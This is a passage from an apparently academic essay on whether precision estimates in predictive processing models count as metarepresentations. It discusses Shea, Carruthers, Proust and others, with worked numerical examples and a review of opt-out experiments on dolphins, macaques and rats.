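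However, their own example gives some support to the first-order reading. A man wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner, which turns out to be clothes on a chair. Pain and Mann assign the content "there is a sinister figure", which is about the room, to both the predictions and the prediction errors. On their account, an error signal apparently has one content about a prediction and another about the world, so showing that it represents a prediction does not rule out that it also represents the world.

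### What changes when the signal is precision

Shea's argument is about reward errors, and Pain and Mann's is about prediction errors. To apply either argument to precision, one would have to show that there is a representation the precision estimate could be about, that the estimate concerns that representation's content, and that this explains why using the estimate works.

If prediction errors are representations, the first requirement is easy to meet. The second also looks achievable. In the tree example, errors are in metres, so a precision of 3 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.58 metres. That figure measures how far a prediction and a reading differ in content, not a property of the neurons or circuits that carry them.

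The imperative half of Shea's argument applies less well to precision estimates. A reward error carries an instruction to change the expectation it is about. The instruction in a precision estimate, such as "let this error count for more", changes how much effect the prediction error has but leaves the error itself as it is.

The third requirement is harder to assess, and the answer depends on which precision one considers. The network's prior precision, for example, determines how much weight its own prediction gets. Suppose that every tree on a route is 16 metres away and the camera always reads 16, but the network always predicts 10 and cannot revise that prediction. With the sensory precision fixed at 3 and the prior precision initially at 1, the network's estimate is 14.5 metres. The errors are large, so the learning rule lowers the prior precision until it settles at about 0.03, and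 the estimate rises to about 15.9.

The lower precision has improved the estimate. It could be representing that the network's predictions are usually about 6 metres out, which is true and explains why giving them less weight helps. It cannot be accurately representing that trees vary widely in distance, because their distance doesn't vary at all. The rat that expected too little juice shows the same pattern.

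The precision is most economically described as tracking the size of the gap between the predicted and actual distances of the trees. A defender of the first-order reading could say that it instead represents how far the trees stand from a point 10 metres away. But if the network predicts 10 metres for half the trees and 22 for the other half, and is still 6 metres out every time, it settles on the same precision even though there is no longer a single point from which all the distances are measured.

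The argument is weaker for sensory precision. When fog scatters the readings, discounting them helps, and whenever it helps for this reason, visibility is in fact poor. A low precision estimate could therefore represent the weather. If a dirty lens scatters the readings instead, the estimate no longer tracks the weather, but it could represent the condition of the camera, which is also first-order content. In an animal, the equivalent would be the condition of the eye. A representation that the eye is unreliable is about the animal's own body, but not about one of its representations.

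### Why correlation cannot decide

We could try to settle what the precision estimate is about by finding what it correlates with most closely. Fog makes errors larger, and larger errors lower the estimate. Since the errors are the more immediate cause, the estimate will usually follow them more closely than the fog, which seems to favour the view that it is about errors.

Sebastián and Artiga show in *Information and Metacognition* why this reasoning proves too much. They examine Marius Usher's theory, on which a state R represents a thing S if S is more likely than anything else to produce R, and if R makes S more probable than any other state of the system does. The theory is meant to capture neuroscientists' practice of saying that a cell represents whatever stimulus makes it respond most strongly.

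In their example, someone watches a red object move. Separate parts of the visual system represent its colour and its motion, and a later state combines them. The combined state should represent a red moving object. But the object produces that state only through the earlier ones, so the combined state will usually correlate at least as well with them as with the object. If an illusion makes a stationary red object appear to move, the earlier and later states still occur together, although nothing is moving. By Usher's conditions, the combined state could then be about earlier stages of vision. This is clearest when the colour and motion states are taken together, since the motion state also occurs when people see moving things that are not red. If correlation were enough to make one state represent another, much ordinary perception would be metarepresentation.

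In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, a later version of the argument, Sebastián and Artiga keep a role for information in theories of content but deny that statistical dependence alone can determine content. They consider whether adding biological function would help. For precision, this means that a perfect correlation between an estimate and the variance of a network's errors would not settle what the estimate represents, and a weaker correlation with fog would not make its content first-order. Shea's kind of argument avoids the problem because it assigns the content that explains successful behaviour.

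### From attention to a self

In a master's thesis at Georgia State University, *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, Frank Wotton (2024) reaches a more ambitious conclusion. He argues that if attention is the optimisation of precision, then any predictive processing agent capable of attention can explicitly represent itself as an agent. That would include beetles, if they are such agents. Wotton finds this surprising and, rather than simply accepting it, presents it as a consequence that supporters of this theory of attention have to deal with.

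The argument's first premise is that every predictive processing agent capable of attention has a self-model that can be wrong. Its second premise is that an agent with both this capacity and a fallible self-model can explicitly represent itself as an agent.

Wotton takes his idea of the self from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, before realising that he was that shopper. The person he believed was making a mess had been him all along, but he had no reason to stop and deal with his own sack until he connected the belief with himself. In Perry's theory, he connected it with his *self-notion*, a store of information that a person gets in ways that normally tell her only about herself, and that guides actions that normally affect only her. Feeling the position of one's arm is one such way of getting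 information, and scratching an itch is one such action.

To support the first premise, Wotton argues that all action probably depends on simple movements like these. Contracting the biceps normally bends one's own elbow and nobody else's, and feedback from the body guides the movement. Any agent that acts therefore has a self-notion, which Wotton counts as a self-model. This self-model can be wrong, as when someone feels her face flush and concludes that she is blushing when she isn't.

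The second premise concerns precision. An agent whose self-model can be wrong will sometimes have prediction errors about itself, for instance when its arm is not where it predicted. Attention raises the gain on reliable errors, some of which will be about the agent, and Wotton calls this self-attention. He adds that whatever an agent attends to is explicit by Daniel Dennett's standard. Information is explicit in this sense if the system contains a physical token of it, a scheme that gives the token a meaning and a mechanism that reads it.

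To move from attention in general to self-attention, Wotton also has to assume that an agent that can optimise some precisions can optimise the precisions of errors from its own body. But an agent might be able to adjust the gain on visual errors while the gain on bodily errors stayed fixed, as Millidge and colleagues suggest may be the case for hunger and pain. Such an agent would have the capacity for attention and a fallible self-model, but it could not attend to itself in Wotton's sense.

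The step to *explicit* self-representation is weaker still. Suppose an animal's brain raises the gain on an error signal about its elbow. The signal carries information about the joint's angle, but it need not specify whose elbow it is, because the nerves that deliver it come from only one body. Wotton says that information of this kind is at first implicit in representations of the surroundings. Raising the gain gives the information more influence but does not add a representation of the elbow's owner. Wotton could answer that signals about the body are the self-notion, so attending to them is attending to oneself. But then "representing itself as an agent" means little more than using information about one's body to move it, which is far less than Perry's realization in the supermarket that he was the shopper spilling sugar.

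Wotton considers the objection that his conclusion is trivial because self-notions are so easy to have that even a robot vacuum cleaner might have one. He replies that the self-notions that matter are explicit ones, which are harder to have. Yet a robot that stores its battery level, reads the stored value and returns to its dock when the value is low appears to meet all three of Dennett's conditions, so the stricter standard does not obviously exclude it.

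Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that precision estimates are metarepresentations. A representation of an elbow's angle is first-order, because the elbow is part of the body. Self-representational theories of consciousness also require a state that represents itself, not just an agent that does. Wotton calls precision optimisation second-order only in the architectural sense, because it applies error minimisation to errors. The self in his argument comes from the signals that attention selects, not from the precision that selects them.

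Wotton lists four possible responses: accepting that self-representation is common, rejecting the theory of attention, rejecting Perry's theory of the self, or denying that every organism is a predictive processing agent. He leans towards the last, which would limit predictive processing to brains or to some brains. The objections by Ransom and colleagues also make rejecting the theory of attention attractive.

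### Estimates of one's own noise

Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, address precision more directly. They use "higher-order representation" for a state that is about a first-order representation, for instance about how strong or noisy that representation is. They propose that the brain builds such representations of uncertainty by combining current evidence with prior expectations, which is how many scientists think it builds perceptions.

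Suppose a woman sees a bird out of the corner of her eye. Her brain makes a momentary estimate of how noisy the signal is, which Peters and Azimi Asrari call *likelihood-like*. It also has a *prior-like* representation of how noisy signals from the edge of vision usually are. It combines the two into a *posterior-like* representation, and her report of how sure she is depends on that. If u is the uncertainty in the first-order representation and e is the current estimate of it, then

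p(u | e) ∝ p(e | u) × p(u)

Suppose a signal is either clear or noisy, and the momentary estimate is "noisy" for 70% of noisy signals and 20% of clear ones. If the brain's prior is that 75% of signals from the edge of vision are noisy, an estimate of "noisy" raises the probability that the signal is noisy to about 91%. If the prior is 25%, the same estimate raises it to about 54%. A person with the second prior would be surer of what she saw, even though her eyes gave her the same information.

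Peters and a colleague had already tested part of this idea in a 2022 study of central and peripheral vision, which found that simple errors in the expected level of noise could explain why people's reported certainty sometimes departs from their accuracy. The rest of the proposal is mostly a plan for research. Peters and Azimi Asrari say that nearly all studies have looked for brain activity that correlates with people's reports, which would reveal the posterior-like representation but not what went into it. Existing techniques can estimate the noise in brain scans, but this differs from the noise in a representation, and the brain is unlikely to estimate its own noise by the same method.

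The formula does not determine what these states are about. If u stood for the density of fog and e for an estimate of it, the calculation would be the same. Peters and Azimi Asrari define higher-order representations as being about first-order ones and then explain how a brain could construct them. The calculation itself provides no argument that a given estimate is about a first-order representation.

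Their example of peripheral vision creates a difficulty for the first-order reading, though. The bird and the air are the same whether or not the woman looks straight at the bird, so an expectation that signals from the corner of the eye are noisy is hard to interpret as an expectation about the weather. It could still be about the eye, or about how hard it is to see things at that angle. A better test would keep the scene, the eye and the direction of gaze fixed and change only how much attention the woman paid to the bird. If attention changed the noise in her visual processing and her estimate of the noise changed with it, neither the air nor the eye would explain the new estimate. Carruthers and Williams rely on similar evidence when they treat a signal that rises with fatigue as a signal of mental effort.

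In 2008 the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposed that the brain has to learn how its own signals behave statistically, including how much they vary, to decide when a signal is strong enough to count as seeing something. Suppose random activity in the visual system averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the brain treats anything above 2 as a sighting. Random activity will pass that cut-off about 2% of the time. If the standard deviation doubles and the cut-off stays at 2, false sightings rise to about 16%. The brain would have to move the cut-off to 4 to bring them back to about 2%. Lau linked conscious perception to this learning, which can go wrong.

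However, a system can move the cut-off to the right place without representing variance. It could raise the cut-off a little after each false sighting and lower it a little after each miss. The cut-off would end up reflecting the variance of the signals, but the system might contain only a rule about when to respond. Lau's proposal needs evidence that the brain stores the variance separately and can use it for something else, such as setting a new cut-off at once when false sightings become more or less harmful.

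Lau later gave the monitoring mechanism a further task, which Peters and Azimi Asrari describe as estimating whether a first-order representation comes from the outside world or from imagination or noise. If the mechanism classifies noise as real, the person hallucinates. The origin of a representation looks like a fact about the representation, so this estimate is among the more promising candidates for higher-order content. But a signal that marks the image of a face as real could also represent that a face is there. To rule out that reading, one would need a case in which the mechanism marks an image as imaginary while the brain still represents that a face is present, as when someone pictures a friend she knows is standing behind her.

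## Which precision signals are first-order by each criterion

Carruthers, Proust and Shea would classify precision signals differently, partly because they disagree about metacognition and partly because "precision signal" covers several mechanisms. A signal that corrects a mistaken precision estimate is much more likely to be a representation than a weight that a designer chose before training, which is unlikely to represent anything.

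### Four criteria and five mechanisms

Under Carruthers's criterion, a signal is higher-order only if it represents another state, not if it merely controls that state or monitors its content.

A signal passes the model-free test, from Carruthers and Williams's 2022 revision, if it represents one of the system's own states or processes, as they think mental effort does. One can apply the test to a network by checking whether precision, like effort, changes with the network's own processing while the world stays the same, and whether the system weighs it in a decision.

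Proust's criterion requires that the whole agent control an activity with an informational goal, so a signal that fails it could still be about another representation. Shea's condition is that the signal's correctness conditions involve the content of another representation. He assigns a signal this kind of content where it explains why using the signal works.

Four of the mechanisms come from the earlier account of how networks set precision: a fixed weight, a running average of squared errors, a precision computed from current higher-level activity, and the second-order error that corrects that computed precision. The fifth is a policy, a separate component that takes the precision as input and determines whether the system answers or opts out.

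| Mechanism | Aboutness | Model-free test | Control by the agent | Shea's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Represents nothing | Fails | Not metacognitive | Represents nothing |
| Running average of squared errors | First-order* | Contested | Not metacognitive* | Contested |
| Precision computed from current activity | First-order* | Fails | Not metacognitive* | First-order* |
| Second-order error | First-order | Contested | Not metacognitive | Metarepresentational |
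| Separate policy that reads precision | First-order | Contested | Contested | Contested |

An asterisk marks a verdict an author has given on a closely related case. The other verdicts are inferences from the criteria. Carruthers and Williams deny that attention is metacognitive, and their denial carries over to precision if attention is the optimisation of precision. Proust describes the weighting of the senses by their reliability as subpersonal. Shea assigns first-order contents to patterns of neural firing that carry a whole probability distribution.

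### Fixed and computed precision

A fixed weight is the easiest case to classify. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* distinguishes representing a regularity from merely presupposing it. A system's computations can depend on a regularity in the world without making it available to any other computation. A network that gives every error a precision of 1 presupposes that all its signals are equally reliable, but nothing in the network varies with their reliability or could misrepresent it on a particular occasion.

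Modellers' descriptions make precision computed from current activity look more like a metarepresentation. Granier and colleagues write that each cortical area predicts the activity of the area below and estimates the precision of its own prediction. The prediction and the activity are both representations, so the estimate seems to be about at least one of them.

This reasoning is too permissive. The higher area also sends down a mean, which is equally a prediction of the lower area's activity, so the mean would count as a metarepresentation too. The "cucumber" unit's prediction of green would then be about neurons in a colour area and not about the colour of cucumbers. As Sebastián and Artiga argue, a regular connection with another representation is not enough for metarepresentation.

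The phrase "the precision of a prediction" is also misleading. In a forecast of 15 degrees, give or take 3, the "give or take 3" is the precision of the forecast, but it is about tomorrow's temperature, not about the forecast. Granier and colleagues treat precision in much the same way, as an extension of what a cortical area predicts. In one of their examples, the brain can confidently predict bananas on a banana farm, less confidently predict them in a tropical forest, and confidently predict their absence in a desert. The precision differs because the presence or absence of bananas is more predictable on a farm or in a desert than in a forest.

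Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, concludes that some real neural codes are first-order. He discusses an experiment in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and earned a reward for moving their eyes in the shared direction. The researchers proposed that the firing of neurons in one visual area represents how probable each direction is at that instant, and that a second area adds up this evidence over time.

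The firing pattern in the second area carries information about many other things, including the firing in the first area and the light on the monkey's retina. Shea counts information as content only if it helps explain how the monkey earns its rewards, and here that is the probability of each direction. So a signal can include a measure of spread and correlate with other representations even though its content is only about the dots.

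Shea also proposes a way to test whether a signal represents a distribution. Suppose a signal occurs whenever an object crosses the centre of an animal's visual field. While the animal was learning, the objects' speeds averaged 100 degrees per second, with a standard deviation of 10. If the average later drops to 95 and the standard deviation rises to 15, the animal's behaviour will go wrong more often. Shea proposes that if the signal represents the distribution of speeds from the learning period, the distance between that distribution and the new one should explain how often the behaviour fails, or by how much.

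A critic could say that the spread is part of how the signal represents a speed, not part of what it represents. Shea takes this option seriously. A probability might be part of a content, such as "there is a 70% chance of rain", or it might resemble the degree of a belief whose content is just that it will rain. Carruthers's strengths are of the second kind, since he holds that the degree of a belief belongs to the state. Shea thinks that when different features of one object carry different probabilities, the probabilities belong in the content, which favours treating the cucumber unit's precisions for colour and size as content. The verdict is the same either way, because neither a probability of rain nor a weak belief in rain is about a representation.

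### When the prediction is biased

A running average of squared errors is harder to classify because it mixes two sources of error. Suppose a tree stands 12 metres away, and a camera's readings scatter around 12 with a variance of 1. The network predicts a reading of 10 every time and is slow to correct this. Its errors average 2 metres, so

mean squared error = 1 + 2² = 5

and the learned precision settles at 1/5, or 0.2. Without the bias, it would have settled at 1.

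The estimate is wrong if it represents noise in the world or the camera, because the readings have only a fifth of the variance it implies. But it is right if it represents how far the network's predictions usually fall from the readings, since a mean squared error of 5 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.2 metres.

Neither interpretation follows from the arithmetic alone. Someone who thinks the estimate is wrong about the noise has to show that its job is to track noise. They could argue that evolution or training kept the mechanism because predictions were usually unbiased, so low precision usually meant noisy readings. Someone who thinks the estimate is right about the network's errors has to show that predictions are representations, and that using the estimate works because it matches how far the predictions' contents are from the readings. Both interpretations give the same number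 when predictions are unbiased, so only biased predictions can distinguish them.

Shea looks at how the system uses the estimate. In the model by Granier and colleagues, the precision of a prediction determines how strongly the prediction resists evidence in the area that receives it, and how strongly an error changes the area that sent the prediction.

The low estimate helps with the first of these. Suppose the network combines its prediction of 10 with one camera reading and gives the reading its correct precision of 1. If it gives the prediction a precision of 0.2, the combined estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.81. If it gives the prediction a precision of 1, matching the noise, the error is 1.25. The noise is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from giving less weight to a bad prediction.

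The low estimate harms learning. The connection weights that produce a prediction change in proportion to the error multiplied by its precision, so with a precision of 0.2 they change a fifth as fast as they would at 1. Granier and colleagues justify such slow learning because an error in an unconfident prediction might be noise. In this case, though, most of the error is bias, which learning should correct. The network learns slowly because it treats this bias as noise, and this failure is easiest to explain if the estimate is wrong about the noise.

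The same number therefore seems to be about the network's errors in one use and about noise in the other. Shea's discussion of frog vision suggests a compromise. When a frog sees a fly, the early visual signal usually serves several purposes, so Shea gives it a general content such as "little black thing" instead of "fly". By analogy, the precision estimate might mean that predictions and readings usually differ by about 2.2 metres. This content refers to predictions, so it would be metarepresentational.

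The compromise has a drawback, because it implies that the network learns badly from a true estimate. That is possible, just as someone can know that her guesses are usually far off and wrongly blame bad luck. But it places the mistake in how the network uses the estimate, and a defender of the first-order reading can reasonably ask why the mistake isn't in the estimate itself. Shea's condition doesn't clearly classify the estimate until that question is answered.

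The model-free test is also contested here. If the bias grows from 0 to 2 while the tree, the air and the camera stay the same, the learned precision drops from 1 to 0.2. Precision therefore depends on the system's own state, as mental effort does. But this dependence does not prove that the signal is about that state, as Perner's hot room example shows. Also, unlike the effort signal, the running average plays no part in deciding what to do.

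Carruthers's treatment of other cases suggests that he would classify a running average of errors as first-order. Carruthers and Williams hold that a process can monitor the contents of perceptions for relevance without representing the perceptions. A running average likewise works on the contents of errors, which are distances in metres. On this reading, it summarises how the world has differed from the network's predictions. But his definition of metacognition leaves open what makes a signal about something, so he could accept the argument from biased predictions and change his verdict without changing the definition.

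### The error in a precision estimate

The second-order error is a better candidate for metarepresentation than precision. It corresponds closely to Shea's reward prediction error, with the precision estimate in place of the expected reward and the squared prediction error in place of the reward received.

Shea's main argument also applies here. A prediction error of 2 gives a second-order error of about −1.83 if the precision is 3, but zero if the precision is 0.25. The signal therefore depends on the network's precision estimate as well as the size of the prediction error. Its content would be that the estimated variance is too high or too low by a certain amount, with an instruction to revise it.

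This verdict doesn't depend on what the precision estimate is about. If the estimate represents fog, the second-order error is about a representation of fog. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* makes a similar remark about reward, that we can be surer that the error signal is a metarepresentation than we can be of how the brain represents the expected rewards.

However, the second-order error also travels up the hierarchy and changes the network's estimate of the weather. In that role, it could mean that the readings are more scattered than they would be in clear weather, which is first-order content. Its role in correcting the precision weights fits Shea's argument better, because there it improves an estimate by indicating how wrong that estimate is.

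The signal can still miss a large mistake in the network's estimate of the noise. Granier and colleagues expect second-order errors to average zero only when the precision estimate captures the true precision. With a noise variance of 1 and a bias of 2, they average zero at a precision of 0.2, which implies a mean squared error of 5 and matches the actual one. The statement therefore holds only if "true precision" means the inverse of the mean squared error. The signal is correct as an instruction about that quantity, but as a check on the noise estimate, it would fail to detect that the estimated variance is five times too high.

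Carruthers would probably reject the metarepresentational verdict, given his 2021 criticism of Shea. He could say that the second-order error adjusts a number without representing it, which would make the error first-order or not a representation at all. This reply is less secure under the model-free test, because the error's size varies with a discrepancy inside the system, and other processes depend on that size. Unlike mental effort, the second-order error isn't used to decide what to do, but the definition of model-free metacognition doesn't strictly require that. Proust's criterion excludes the second-order error more clearly, because no agent uses it to decide anything.

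### Opting out when the noise changes

When a policy uses precision, the precision estimate influences a decision. Whether the policy needs precision as a separate input depends on how noise affects the opt-out calculation.

With food worth 1, a time-out −2 and skipping 0, the monkey should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 2/3. Put the boundary between sparse and dense at zero, and let x be the density that the monkey's visual system registers on one trial. The noise has a standard deviation of σ. If sparse and dense boxes are equally likely and the monkey has no reason to expect one density over another (a flat prior), the probability that a box with a positive x is dense is

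p = Φ(x/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. This probability reaches 2/3 when x/σ is about 0.43. The same holds for sparse boxes on the other side of the boundary, so the monkey should skip every box that registers within 0.43 standard deviations of zero.

The monkey should skip signals between −0.43 and 0.43 if σ is 1, and between −0.86 and 0.86 if σ is 2. With a signal of 0.6, the probability of answering correctly is about 0.73 in the first case, and answering is worth 0.18. In the second, the probability is about 0.62 and answering is worth −0.15. The monkey should therefore answer in the first case and skip in the second, although the box looks equally dense in both.

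This seems to require the monkey to keep track of its own noise, but it can follow the rule in two ways. One is to store the noise level and move the cut-offs, so that they are at 0.43 on a clear day and 0.86 on a noisy one. The other is to scale the evidence before it reaches the decision and keep the cut-off at 0.43. Since σ is one over the square root of the precision π, the scaled evidence is

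z = x√π

When σ doubles, π falls to a quarter and z halves. The decision process receives only z and compares its size with 0.43, so it responds the same way whether z is small because the box is near the boundary or because the signal is noisy.

z is the kind of strength signal Carruthers needs, since it affects only how strongly the monkey holds a belief about the box. So if something in the monkey's visual system does the scaling, changes in noise give no reason to credit the monkey with a representation of its own uncertainty. A monkey that moved its cut-offs instead would make the same choices, so the pattern of skipping can't show which method the monkey uses.

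The right scaling depends on the task. Predictive coding networks normally multiply an error by its precision, not by the square root of its precision. With densities spread evenly, a fixed cut-off of 0.43 on πx would make a monkey with a σ of 2 skip every signal up to 1.72, including answers worth about 0.4. If the boxes came in only two densities, 1 and −1, then 2πx would be the logarithm of the odds that the box is dense, and a fixed cut-off on πx would be exactly right. Doubling σ would then make the range of skipped signals four times as wide. In either task, a single number is enough to decide whether to skip.

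One way to give precision a separate role is to make the monkey accept or decline a trial before it sees the box. The monkey then has no evidence to scale, so its choice has to depend on something like the noise level. In the task with two densities, a monkey that accepts a trial and then has to answer will be right about 84% of the time if σ is 1, which makes the trial worth 0.52, and about 63% of the time if σ is 3, which makes it worth −0.11. To decline trials only on noisy days, the monkey would need access to precision or to a cue that correlates with it.

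Even then, Carruthers could say that the monkey represents boxes as hard to see today. He recommends that comparative psychologists study executive control and metarepresentation separately, and such a policy could involve executive control without metarepresentation. Under the model-free test, the policy is linked to a decision, unlike a running average, so whether it passes depends on what precision tracks. If precision falls only in fog, the policy fails. If precision also falls when the network's own processing becomes less reliable in the same conditions, it closely resembles mental effort, and Carruthers and Williams would need a reason to treat the two differently.

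Shea's condition is contested for a related reason. Reading a signal doesn't change what would make it correct, so the policy alone can't turn a first-order precision estimate into a metarepresentation. But Shea says there is often good reason to treat uncertainty as second-order content about one's own psychological states. He imagines a system that initially gives six options equal probabilities but is highly uncertain about them. After many samples, it becomes fairly certain that each option has a probability of one sixth. The probabilities haven't changed, so the lower uncertainty seems to concern the system's estimate of them. Shea says he doesn't know whether any system without concepts works like this.

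He suggests that uncertainty in such a system might guide the search for information while the probabilities guide bets. Opting out resembles betting, since the monkey compares a risky answer with a safe alternative and learns nothing about the box by skipping. A policy that chooses only between answering and opting out therefore needs the probabilities but no separate measure of how well-founded they are. That measure would become useful if the policy could also choose to look again.

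Proust might count the policy as metacognitive, because deciding whether a box is dense has an informational goal and opting out is something the whole animal does. In a post on The Brains Blog, she calls the cues that predict success "second-order features" because the brain finds them in its own activity, and precision could be one such cue. But a rule such as "skip whenever precision is below 1" would not be enough, because in the earlier fog example it would make the network skip a trial it had a 99% chance of getting right.

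A policy that learned from experience when low precision led to mistakes would meet Proust's calibration requirement, but it might lack the feelings through which, in her account, cues reach the agent. Her remarks on unnoticed squinting suggest that function is enough, while her reply to the charge of triviality suggests that feelings matter. It is therefore unclear how her criterion applies to a computer program without feelings.

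Proust thinks metarepresentation requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, so passing her criterion would not make the policy metarepresentational. By that standard, even the second-order error isn't a metarepresentation.

### Representing another signal is not representing oneself

Suppose that Shea's condition favours the metarepresentational interpretation and that a precision estimate is about a prediction error. The error is about the gap between a prediction and a reading, and the estimate is about how large such errors usually are. Neither state is about itself. The second-order error is a third state, which is about the precision estimate.

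Adding more levels doesn't produce self-representation. A network could estimate the precision of its precision estimate, and so on, but each estimate would be about the one below it, and the top one would have nothing above it. Closing the chain into a loop doesn't produce self-representation either. If two signals each estimated the other's reliability, it would not follow that either was about itself, because aboutness doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. For example, a complaint about a weather forecast need not be about the weather.

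Merging the states is more promising, because a self-representing state has to be a single state. A precision-weighted error is a single number, but multiplying an error by a precision loses information about each. On the clear day in the tree example, both weighted errors were 4.5, although one came from an error of 1.5 with a precision of 3 and the other from an error of 4.5 with a precision of 1, so the number 4.5 can't indicate how reliable it is.

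Neural codes that carry a whole probability distribution in one pattern of firing avoid this loss. Shea points out that in the moving-dots experiment, the pattern does not have separate parts for the directions and their probabilities. But it still represents the dots rather than itself.

Self-representation would require a signal whose own properties help determine whether it is correct. Suppose three signals in a network have variances of 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth gives the average variance of all four. The correct average is 2 if the fourth signal's own variance is 2, but 3 if its own variance is 6. Whether the fourth signal is correct therefore depends partly on its own variance, so it represents itself as one member of a group, just as "every sentence in this book is in English" applies to itself.

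The network would also have to use the fourth signal in a way that depended on the average including that signal's own variance. For example, it could give the fourth signal less influence when that variance pushed the average up. If the network would do just as well with an average of the other three, Shea's approach gives no reason to include the fourth signal in its own content. Ordinary precision estimates aren't part of their own content, since each one concerns the errors of some other signal.

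Even this signal would not satisfy a self-representational theory of consciousness, because it represents only variances and not also something seen, such as an apple. Sebastián and Artiga trace the rival higher-order theories to David Rosenthal's principle that conscious states are those one is aware of oneself as being in, and they add that defenders of same-order theories, such as Kriegel, accept it too. The principle requires awareness of oneself as well as of the state, and a signal could represent its own variance without representing the subject it belongs to.

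## Experiments on animals and infants

An animal that opts out at the right moments could be responding to the stimulus, to its history of rewards, or to the strength of a signal in its own brain. Carruthers's account needs only the last of these.

### What counts as a demonstration

*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) sets four criteria for showing metacognition in the laboratory. The animal must perform a main behaviour that experimenters can score, such as classifying a tone, and its accuracy must vary. It must also have a second behaviour, such as opting out, from which experimenters can infer monitoring. Finally, experimenters must show that this behaviour correlates with accuracy, preferably by controlling what the animal knows.

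Several species meet these criteria, but Hampton stresses that meeting them doesn't identify the mechanism. The animal may have learned which stimuli or conditions tend to lead to poor outcomes, it may use its own hesitation as a cue, or it may opt out because its tendency to make any other response is weaker. Hampton infers introspection, meaning the animal's access to its own cognitive states, only where an experiment excludes these alternatives.

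On Carruthers's account, a subject can have a weak belief that a box is dense without introspecting it. The belief is private, so an observer can't use it as a cue. An experiment that excludes all of Hampton's alternatives to introspection therefore still leaves a first-order explanation.

### From pitch to sameness

The first animal study, published in 1995, tested one bottlenose dolphin. As Smith and colleagues describe it, the dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any tone between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin used it most for tones 14 Hz below 2,100 Hz, a difference of about an eighth of a semitone. On easy trials it swam to the paddles so fast that its bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, and on hard ones it slowed down and wavered.

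Hampton thinks that any of his four mechanisms could explain this. Difficulty rose with pitch, so the dolphin could have learned to decline tones in the range where it had mostly received time-outs. Its wavering could also have served as a cue. Hampton suggests moving the whole task to a new range, where the dolphin would have to distinguish 3,100 Hz from tones of 2,200 to 3,099 Hz. A dolphin that had learned about particular tones would have to relearn the task, while a dolphin of the kind Carruthers describes would pass at once, because a tone close to the new boundary would produce only a weak belief about its pitch.

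The basic sparse-dense task has the same weakness, since the hard boxes are always those of middling density. In 1997, Wendy Shields and colleagues therefore had two macaques judge whether pairs of boxes had the same density or different densities. They mixed pairs of different overall density, so no particular density signalled a hard trial. The macaques still opted out most when the answer was least clear, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people. This rules out density itself as the cue, but the macaques could still have relied on the apparent difference between the boxes, which is also a fact about the boxes.

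### How a model without monitoring can opt out

In 1999, Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth proposed a stricter test. An animal that knows when it doesn't know should be more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take, and this *chosen-forced advantage* should grow with difficulty. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal applied the test to rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. On two thirds of trials, it first chose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three.

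In Foote and Crystal's experiment, three rats declined the test more often when the durations were difficult, and were more accurate when they had chosen to take it. *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), a blog post, points out that five other rats did not decline, and suggests that the three successful rats might have learned a response to medium-length sounds. Hampton makes the related criticism that Foote and Crystal did not test the rats with new stimuli.

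A further problem is that a rat guessing blindly between two answers gets three pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining. A rat that cared only about its average reward would therefore have no reason to decline any test. The three rats that declined presumably preferred a certain reward to a gamble, so differences in attitude to risk could explain why the others behaved differently.

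Formal models soon showed that the chosen-forced advantage doesn't require monitoring. *Metacognition in animals* (Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, 2009) describes a behavioural economic model that assumes only that perception is noisy and that the animal makes whichever response has the highest payoff for the stimulus as it perceives it. In the model, the animal opts out more often on hard trials and is more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones.

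Crystal and Foote (2009), in a different paper also called *Metacognition in animals*, reach the same conclusion about their own rats using a model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008. In this model, the tendency to answer "short" weakens as a noise sounds longer, and the tendency to answer "long" weakens as it sounds shorter. The tendency to decline is the same for every noise, and the rat makes whichever response has the strongest tendency.

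Suppose durations run from 0 to 10, with the boundary at 5. Let the strength of "short" be e^(−0.4x), where x is the duration the rat perceives, and let the strength of "long" be its mirror image. Declining has a constant strength of 0.2. At x = 2, "short" has a strength of about 0.45, the highest of the three, so the rat chooses it. At x = 5, "short" and "long" each have a strength of about 0.14, so the rat declines. It declines whenever the perceived duration is between about 4 and 6.

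Now suppose the noise in perception has a standard deviation of 1, and the rat hears a sound whose true duration is 4.5. On a forced trial, the rat answers correctly whenever the sound seems shorter than 5, which happens about 69% of the time. If it can decline, it takes the test only when the sound seems shorter than 4 or longer than 6, and it is then right about 82% of the time. Accuracy rises even though nothing in the model estimates the rat's chance of success, because declining removes the trials on which the sound seemed close to the boundary, where errors are most likely.

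This is a serious objection to using the chosen-forced advantage as proof of metacognition, but a model can fit the data without being correct. For about 3,000 sparse-dense trials by one macaque, an associative model of this kind, with a flat threshold, missed the observed response rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points. A model in which the macaque set two cut-offs for its uncertainty missed them by 1.4 points, and both models had two adjustable parameters. They describe almost the same behaviour, so the useful question is what the strengths in the associative model are supposed to record.

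### When rewards no longer follow answers

Associative models usually assume that response strengths reflect past rewards, so several experiments weakened the link between answers and rewards. In 2006, Michael Beran and colleagues had two macaques judge whether a screen showed more or fewer dots than a central number, which changed between sessions. Opting out brought up the next trial without giving the monkeys food or an easier trial, yet both opted out most for numbers close to the central one.

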